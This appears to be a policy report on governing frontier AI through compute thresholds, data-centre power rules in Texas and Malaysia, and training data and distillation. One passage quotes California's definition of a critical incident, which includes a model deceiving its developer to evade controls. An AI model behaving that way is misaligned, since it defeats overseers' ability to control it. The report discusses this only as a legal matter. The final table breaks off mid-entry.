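Suppose a worrying capability, such as expert help with biological weapons, took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2023. Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce such requirements range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 a year. The table uses two rates within that range:

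| Year | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, training a model to the same capability takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower rate and about 5 × 10²³ at the faster one. Both totals are well below the EU and American thresholds. At the faster rate, the compute needed falls below the EU threshold after 15 months. After three years at that rate, a Chinese developer could complete the training in 18 days on the 750 H100s it can still rent from one foreign data centre under the November 2026 rule.

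As with a restriction, how much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to find every model that could help make a biological weapon has to fall as algorithms improve, but one meant to track the few most advanced developers doesn't.

EU law mostly takes the second approach. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. California's legislature also targeted frontier models, but it acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

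### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Even a threshold meant only for frontier models can miss the best one if it used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. A threshold between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the better model.

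This is one case, and it relies on an outside estimate because OpenAI didn't publish either figure. Epoch AI also expected the decline to be temporary, since reinforcement learning can grow to use enormous amounts of compute. If it does, training totals will rise again and the thresholds will regain some of their usefulness.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the legal thresholds. California and New York name reinforcement learning in their definitions, and the EU's general rule covers it. But it makes the total harder to predict, because the simple formula for pretraining doesn't fit a process in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. A developer can also continue this training after release, so a model may cross the threshold when customers are already using it. The Commission therefore tells developers below the threshold to monitor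 their totals throughout a model's life.

### Compute used to run a model

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it produce many answers from which another program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU, US and British approaches and finds that none of them imposes an obligation based on compute used this way. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which the review leaves out, also count only training compute.

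Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use an unusually large amount of compute to run a model. The EU's rule on existing weights covers part of the first three but can't cover the fourth, because running a model adds nothing to the training total.

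Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or answer repeatedly. The real reduction in training compute surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to check which answer is right, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes.

Counting all the compute used to run a model toward the threshold would work poorly, because the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens a day would use 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days. An identical model with few customers would stay below the threshold for years.

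Regulators could instead monitor how people use finished models. Ansari examines 20 methods for doing this. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none of the 20 would work adequately against a state that runs models on its own systems. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than counting the FLOP of a training run.

As computing power shifts from training models to running them, reporting duties that depend on training compute may stop applying. Chip restrictions still limit a country, because without enough chips it can't run many copies of a model or let it reason for long.

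### Distilled models

The Commission lets developers who use distillation leave out the compute used to train the original, or parent, model, even if they trained that model themselves. California and New York don't mention parent models.

Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model with 100 billion parameters is trained on this data, which takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the new model's developer has to count 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although the model's abilities come partly from a training run 46 times as large.

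A company that distils a rival's model usually can't know how much compute the rival used, so it would be difficult to count the parent model's compute toward the new model's total. Counting it would also make many small, harmless models look like frontier systems.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, whether or not they released it. A large developer is therefore still covered if it releases only a distilled version. But it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a distilled model below the threshold, even if that was the only model its customers used.

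### How many models cross each threshold

Efficient models drop below a fixed threshold, but larger budgets push many others above it. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute crosses any threshold about 20 months after the leader.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. For a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was steady at 14 to 16 models a year.

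The forecasts assume that training compute keeps growing, and they would be too high if a few more models broke that trend as GPT-5 did. They still show that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold won't keep limiting the duty to a handful of companies, as originally intended. A regulator could receive hundreds of reports on models that are no longer near the frontier, while a more dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold goes unreported.

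### Moving the threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the Act doesn't set a formula or a timetable. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

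Experts disagree about which way to move the threshold. The erosion example supports lowering it to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less, which makes sense if the duties should still cover old but dangerous capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes sense if the duties should apply only to the current leaders.

A much lower threshold would cover many small developers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would require licensing or monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about 18 days. The others that set such a threshold for monitoring chose 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest proposal would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. A separate post-training limit could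 catch developers that use less compute for pretraining and more for later stages.

A threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models stable. But leading developers rarely disclose how much compute their training runs use, so a smaller company couldn't tell before training whether the duties would apply. That would remove one of the main advantages of basing the duties on compute.

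### Testing capabilities

The EU can already cover a capable model trained with little compute, because the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can use test results or forecasts to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but its duties continue until the Commission agrees. Safeguards the developer has added don't count toward this argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

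A test can measure the capability a government cares about, but the final result comes only after the developer has trained the model. The government also needs evaluators with enough expertise and access. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may produce inconsistent results. Gupta and Reddie, who prefer tests to compute thresholds, warn that companies can influence the findings when evaluators must use interfaces the companies control.

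Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. A fairly low compute threshold could trigger only a notification and basic tests, with the expensive duties reserved for models that score highly. Ansari likewise recommends keeping thresholds as a first screen. The combination would still miss small specialised models, and a regulator would have to process many more notifications.

### Counting all development compute

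Another fix is to count all the compute a company uses to develop models, including research and failed experiments. If a final run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and made up a tenth of the developer's research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would find it harder to avoid a threshold on this total by moving work from the final run into experiments or reward models.

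Experiments are hard to assign to a single model, since one discovery can improve every model a company makes afterwards. Counting the whole company's yearly compute avoids this problem, and cloud providers' billing records could help to check the total. But the total would give regulators little information about any particular model. A reporting duty based on it could also cover a company that uses huge amounts of compute for weather forecasting or drug research, unless the law defined which work counts.

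### Revenue and spending tests

New York's lawmakers first tried a spending test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and also cost more than $100 million in compute. With H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million if an hour on one chip costs $1.42. At any lower price, the same run would be exempt. A spending test therefore weakens as hardware gets cheaper, even if algorithms don't improve.

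Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version of the act replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold.

Revenue is easy to check, at least for listed companies, and better algorithms don't change it. It also shows which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. But a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could build a dangerous model. California and New York also count the revenue of affiliated companies, which helps when a rich parent company owns the laboratory but not when independent investors fund it.

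The revenue test also does not stop the compute threshold from eroding, because both laws apply the two tests together. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no duties under either law. To cover it, a state would have to let revenue trigger the duties without the compute test. That would also cover large companies whose AI is harmless, so the state would probably need a capability test too.

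Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify because the figures come from the developers. Revenue does well on all three for listed companies, but it is the weakest indicator of what a model can do.

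### What the duties have produced so far

The US executive order was in force too briefly to show much. Ansari says it proved that a government can administer compute-based reporting, but that nobody tested whether developers would report accurately and completely if they had reason to hide something.

The EU's duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean it suspects a breach.

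Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, have also promised to follow a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the Act. This shows that they are willing to accept the duties on paper, but companies that sign are probably the least likely to hide a training run.

The Commission has some ways to learn about the others. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who has seen the training records could expose a false compute total that no outside measurement would detect. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations.

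California's law took effect in January 2026, but the incident reports and summaries of internal risks it requires are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, and New York's equivalent will follow a year later.

The number of incidents in those summaries will be a poor measure of compliance, because the legal definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could receive very few reports even if every developer obeyed the law.

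## Electricity supply to data centres

A developer that hides a training run from a regulator risks a fine, but one that can't get power can't run its chips at all. However, governments can withhold power only within their own borders. The United States can stop chips from going to a data centre in China, but only China can refuse to connect that data centre to the grid.

### How a large data centre gets power

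Most data centre operators want a grid connection. The grid operator first studies whether its power stations and lines can serve the new site. The utility then builds or upgrades a substation, where transformers lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the data centre can use. A data centre operator can avoid the wait for a connection by generating its own electricity, usually with gas turbines. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power.

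| Step | Who can refuse or delay it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Site and building | Local government | Varies widely |
| Grid study | Grid operator, under the utility regulator's rules | Over a year in Texas's current round |
| Substation and lines | Utility, regulator, landowners, transformer makers | Over 2 years for a large transformer, sometimes 5 |
| On-site turbines | Environmental regulator, turbine makers | 1–2 years, or 2–3 and more for large turbines |

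Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) give the equipment wait times in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They find that on-site power can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner. But it costs more than grid power in most markets, and it is hard to scale to sites that need gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out of turbines through 2028. Most operators therefore treat turbines as temporary power until the site is connected to the grid.

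### Texas's pause on grid approvals

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to approve no more data centres until they had audited every one in the connection queue. Abbott (2026) gave grid stability as the reason. The queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent came from data centres.

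Many of those data centres will never be built. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of large power users. That is $5 million for a 100-megawatt data centre, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect to be worth about $10 billion over its life. At that price, a developer can afford to reserve places in the queue that it may not use. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT excluded 373 projects (302 gigawatts) from Batch Zero and provisionally put only 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top tier.

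Texas Governor Greg Abbott called his order a pause on all new data centres, but the grid operator ERCOT said it could stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), the pause missed smaller sites, sites with their own power plants, and parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso that lie outside ERCOT's grid.

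A site just under 75 megawatts can still do frontier work. It could run about 50,000 H100s, allowing a fifth extra power for cooling. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in California and New York.

The pause probably delayed few data centres in its first months. Cobler reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026) that ERCOT had always planned to verify the Batch Zero projects, and the order mainly brought the checks forward. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), ERCOT was still aiming in mid-August to deliver the study's results by the original date of 9 April 2027. Few of the several hundred projects in Batch Zero were close to connecting, since ERCOT expected to include only six large projects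 in its August stability assessment and at most seventeen in November's.

The pause could be expensive for a project that was ready, but one still waiting for a transformer lost nothing from it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States loses $178 million in value from a three-month delay and $353 million from a six-month one. The regulator's commissioners planned to discuss the audit on 17 December, four and a half months after the pause began.

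Developers couldn't have avoided a pause this short by switching to turbines, since buying them takes at least a year. The exemption for on-site power mostly helped companies that had already ordered their own generators. A longer pause would give other companies time to get generators too.

### Closing the on-site route

On 21 September Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and water permits, to halt permits for data centres too. A gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid, so the order also covered sites with their own power. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) adds that the order applied to other companies building power plants for data centres. Sites that already had their permits could proceed.

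Two watchdog groups and Abbott's office disagree about how strictly the agency followed the order. The groups counted 35 permitting actions for data-centre projects in the following weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026). In 14 cases the agency had fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it. It had also approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and published notices for three. Abbott's office replied that the order stopped approvals but not processing, and that no permits had been approved. This explains the 14 applications in progress better than the 11 stormwater approvals. The agency later said it had suspended the permits in question, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff could review each application on paper (La Nación's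 *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

The permit halt lasted eight weeks. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on local communities. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause apparently continued, as the National Law Review had found no public notice lifting it as of 28 November.

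Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on new data centres from January 2027. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) cites an environmental policy expert as saying a governor can extend the existing pause largely on her own authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks or giving communities a say would probably need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate.

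### Local opposition

Towns and counties can delay a proposed data centre before it reaches the grid operator. Most of the figures news reports give for these delays come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | – | About $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
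| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter count, and PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives the total for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) relays the second-quarter figures reported by Bloomberg. Its headline describes all 45 projects as blocked, but the wording in the article is "blocked or delayed". The difference matters because a cancelled project never uses its chips, while a delayed one may open a few months late or move to the next county.

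The totals also can't show how much computing power the country lost, because they measure the announced value of projects. Developers may have exaggerated that value and would have spent it over several years. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital projects in 2026. Opposition on this scale can change where and when they build, but it hasn't stopped them from expanding.

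Developers who generate power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they give neighbours another reason to object. Permit requirements slow these developers only if they wait for the permits. Tom's Hardware reports criticism of Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre, which ran on 59 gas turbines without permits and polluted communities in Mississippi.

### Can a power rule single out AI?

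None of these measures distinguishes AI development from other computing. The August order covered AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage, as The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes. In his letter, Abbott demanded details of each project's power, water, public subsidies, noise and owners, but not of its chips or what they would compute. Local opponents object to a building's effects on their area, which are much the same whether it trains language models or stores photographs.

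ERCOT's audit requires projects to report information or risk being refused a grid connection. By early November, 93 percent of 465 projects had answered its questions on community impact. A regulator could also ask about the number and type of AI chips, and request updates after the site opens.

Governments could give developers a strong reason to report on their AI chips by making reporting a condition of faster approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest offering faster approval to data centres that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. They estimate that approval three months sooner is worth $178 million to a 100-megawatt site, far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a reporting violation. But faster approval loses its appeal once power is plentiful, and a site that is already connected has little to gain from it.

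### What power use reveals

A large AI site is easy to find. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running by December 2025, drawing more than 200 megawatts. A gigawatt site uses as much electricity as a typical nuclear power plant produces, so its utility, its neighbours and anyone with satellite images will know about it.

Small clusters are much harder to notice. The 750 H100s that a Chinese developer can still rent from one foreign data centre draw about one megawatt. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times, so one cluster of that size would be about 0.004 percent of that total.

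Even an exact power reading doesn't show how much AI computing a site can do. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates its H100 and H200 at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, and that chips often use less than their rating. Processors, memory, networking and cooling also use power, in amounts that vary by site. If an inspector knew that a site's AI chips alone were drawing one megawatt at full load, the chips could still be 1,429 H100s or 1,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power, measured by their scores under US export rules.

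A power reading alone cannot verify that a data centre is running AI, because the same electricity could be used to mine bitcoin or forecast the weather. But investigators usually have other evidence, and a reading is more useful when they can compare it with a claim about what is in the building.

Suppose an operator has imported 10,000 H100s and says they are all running in one hall. Their servers should draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If the meter shows 2 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, still in their boxes or somewhere else. An inspector can't tell which from the reading, but it is a reason to visit the building. The test works less well in a shared data centre, where other tenants' power use could hide the shortfall.

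Power figures can also rule out some claims about a whole country. *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, reports that Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that people in the industry estimate half of it serves the Chinese market. Allowing for cooling, that 0.7 gigawatts could run about 470,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match about 740,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that Chinese firms rent about 750,000 H100-equivalents in all of South-East Asia. Malaysia could therefore host a large part of that, though some of the 0.7 gigawatts is used for online shopping and social media. Chinese firms could not, however, be using two million H100s in Malaysia.

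### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The government also wants to know where each site is and who operates it. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

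Operators would also have to pay for electricity they reserve but don't use, so a company that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. The charge is meant mainly to discourage companies from holding grid capacity they don't need, but it would also make an empty data hall more expensive to keep as cover for smuggling.

The plan has several gaps. The minister didn't say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a smuggler could ship out new chips and install old ones in their place. The requirement covers only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An unexplained electricity load could therefore come from chips that nobody had to declare. The government doesn't expect to bring the bill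 to parliament until 2027.

The end user is harder to identify than the chip. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to name their customers' customers, and the ministry had no details of operators' clients in China when the minister answered questions about them. An analyst at MBSB Research says companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Johari expects to gather customer information under the new rules, but power readings won't help him check it, because a chip draws the same power wherever its user is.

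### Spare power and weaker chips in China

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Chinese companies can therefore use energy-inefficient chips and run more of them to make up for each chip's weakness.

Huawei did this with a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. By the ratings used earlier, the system matches about 303 H100s. Nvidia's competing rack has 72 Blackwell chips and matches about 164 H100s if each chip performs like a B200. Huawei's system has almost twice the rated compute but uses more than five times as many chips.

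The extra electricity for Huawei's system is a moderate expense. If a 910C needs as much power as an H100, including its share of the server, the system's 384 chips draw about 480 kilowatts, while 72 B200s draw about 130 kilowatts on the same basis. Huawei's system would then use about twice as much electricity per operation as the B200s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the price of electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States would remove $441 million of value, less than a one-year delay would. Doubling the amount of electricity should cost about the same, as long as the operator can get it.

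An operator with a fixed power supply loses much more. If its site can draw at most 100 megawatts, chips that need twice the electricity per operation halve its output. Spare power prevents that loss, but it doesn't produce more chips. Huawei's expected 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts, including cooling. Running them all year would take about 20 terawatt-hours, a seventh of what China's data centres used in 2024.

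To match the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips. Those chips would need around 59 gigawatts, roughly two thirds of the Texas grid's record demand. China might be able to supply that much power, but Huawei can't increase its chip output 26-fold. A power shortage among Nvidia's customers wouldn't close the gap either, because they would have to leave about 96 percent of their new chips idle for Huawei's output to match the computing power of the rest.

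Abundant power weakens limits on the performance of each chip, since a buyer with enough power and space can install about seven H20s in place of one H100. A limit on the total number of chips still works because extra electricity can't replace a missing chip.

### Why slow power moves construction abroad

Where electricity is scarce, companies care more about how soon they can get it than about its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and compared its value over a twelve-year life cycle. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour matters little.

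| Change for a US data centre | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |

A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first in the model and the United States second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

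The ranking is fragile because the gaps are small. The Emirates lead the United States by 3.5 percent, while a 5 percent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 percent to a data centre's value. The baseline also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. If the war delayed Emirati projects by six months and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall 1.7 percent behind the United States. The estimated cost of delay is also uneven, at $353 million for the first six months, $190 million for the next six and $334 million for the six after that. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of obstacles than for predicting where a particular company will build.

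Early signs support its main prediction. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, think American cloud companies facing limits on construction at home could build in Malaysia instead. Malaysia has already secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres. A long moratorium in Texas could therefore move AI development out of reach of American power regulators without reducing it much.

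### What chip suppliers can still demand

A country that can supply electricity quickly still needs chips from abroad. The United States can refuse export licences or attach conditions to them, and Malaysia's response shows that this works. The Straits Times reports that after Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

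That influence is strongest before delivery but continues afterwards. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a host country that wants to keep its data centres competitive has to return to its suppliers. A host that found another source of good chips would be less subject to that influence, but Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, let alone supply Malaysia.

Host countries gain influence once the data centres are running. They can tax the operators, inspect the sites and set rules for the data inside. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a country or bloc with a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by credibly threatening to switch it off. The more American companies build abroad because they lack power at home, the more of their capacity hosts could threaten to switch off. Washington would then have more to lose by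 cutting off a host's chip supply, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be among the customers waiting for those chips.

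## Training data and access to model outputs

Training a model takes data as well as chips and power. Data is scarce because a developer that has already trained on almost all the good public text can't quickly get more, and a model learns less each time it rereads the same text. Unlike with chips and power, one developer's use of a web page doesn't stop another from using it.

### How much public text is left

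In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Its 90 percent range ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected the largest training runs to need the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

A large error in the estimated size of the stock moves that date by only a few years if datasets grow exponentially. A developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens and doubles the amount every year reaches 100 trillion after 2.7 years, 300 trillion after 4.3 and 1,000 trillion after 6.1. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* already describes internet text as "all but exhausted", which would put the shortage at the early end of Epoch AI's range.

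Economists disagree about how much a shortage of training data will slow AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite three papers that identify high-quality data as a possible bottleneck. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that data won't become the limit because most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data.

### What can replace human text

Public text matters most in pretraining. The later stages need much less data, but of kinds that people rarely publish. The first two columns of this table come from ARI:

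| Stage | Data needed | Possible substitute | What the substitute requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of raw text | Text written by models | Mostly compute |
| Fine-tuning | Millions of selected examples | Answers from a stronger model | Access to that model |
| Reinforcement learning | Millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments | Tasks written by experts or models | Experts, compute or both |

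Generating synthetic data, which is text written by models, can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and its developer keeps the best tenth. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third as much. The developer also needs a way to recognise the best tenth, which is easier for computer code than for essays on foreign policy.

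A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, a setting to work in and a way to score the result. For example, the task might be to repair a faulty program, scored by a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. A model can attempt the same task thousands of times, so a modest number of tasks can use a lot of compute. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024.

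Somebody still has to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. In medicine or law that takes an expert, so a shortage of data becomes a shortage of skilled people. Models can also do part of this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Anthropic's Claude models to write tasks, supply solutions and build the tests.

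A developer that runs out of text needs more compute, more experts or access to a better model. If it turns to compute, a chip restriction becomes more effective, because the developer needs extra chips to replace the missing text.

### Why data is hard to control

Data rates poorly on the four questions for judging a control. Public text is scarce for all the leading developers, so a government can't easily use the shortage against one country. The text has millions of owners, and a developer that loses one source can copy another within days. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Gupta and Reddie recall that Buchanan already thought data "overvalued and overhyped" as a choke point.

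Access can still be unequal. According to ARI, many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number linked to an identity document, while American sites that block automated copying usually do so for every country. ARI's example of weak enforcement is Zhenhua Data, a Shenzhen company that secretly compiled files on more than 2 million people around the world. Its website went offline after the exposure, but ARI found no public report of legal penalties.

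Private data is easier to protect than public data, because a hospital or a bank can refuse to share its records. A specialised collection can matter more for a particular weapon than any amount of general text, as the Zhousidun images of warships show. But once a private collection leaks, it is as easy to copy as a web page.

### What the rules on data achieve

In the EU's training-data summaries, a developer uses the European Commission's template to describe its main datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. A publisher can learn from the list that a developer used its site, but the summary doesn't take any data away from the developer.

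Copyright has mostly affected the price of data. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed that year to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. A settlement of that size would ruin most start-ups, but the largest developers can pay it. The burden also falls mainly on American companies. ARI argues that China's courts would stop being an obstacle if the Communist Party made AI data a priority.

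American limits on data transfers cover sensitive information about people. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give China and several other countries bulk personal data, such as the health records of more than 10,000 Americans. The rule could slow a Chinese developer of medical AI, but it hardly affects the training of a general language model, which relies on public text, code and worked solutions.

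China has broader rules, which require companies to get government approval before sending abroad data that affects national security, the economy, social stability or public health, according to ARI. The rules may keep some Chinese data from foreign developers, but some sensitive data still seems to leave the country. The American company Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of China's leading AI developers, forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic says the forwarded material included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and a Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI programme.

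None of these rules has visibly limited what a general model can do.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets developers make up for a shortage of good training data by using another model to generate it. Originally, a smaller "student" model learned from the probabilities a larger "teacher" assigned to every possible answer. Sokhansanj explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that the term now also covers training on a model's written answers or reasoning, and using one model to grade another's work. The practice is common. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models.

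The dispute is about copying without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in 2025, after the success of R1, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) recalls. Anthropic published counts in February and September 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and in its later report on misuse:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
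|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
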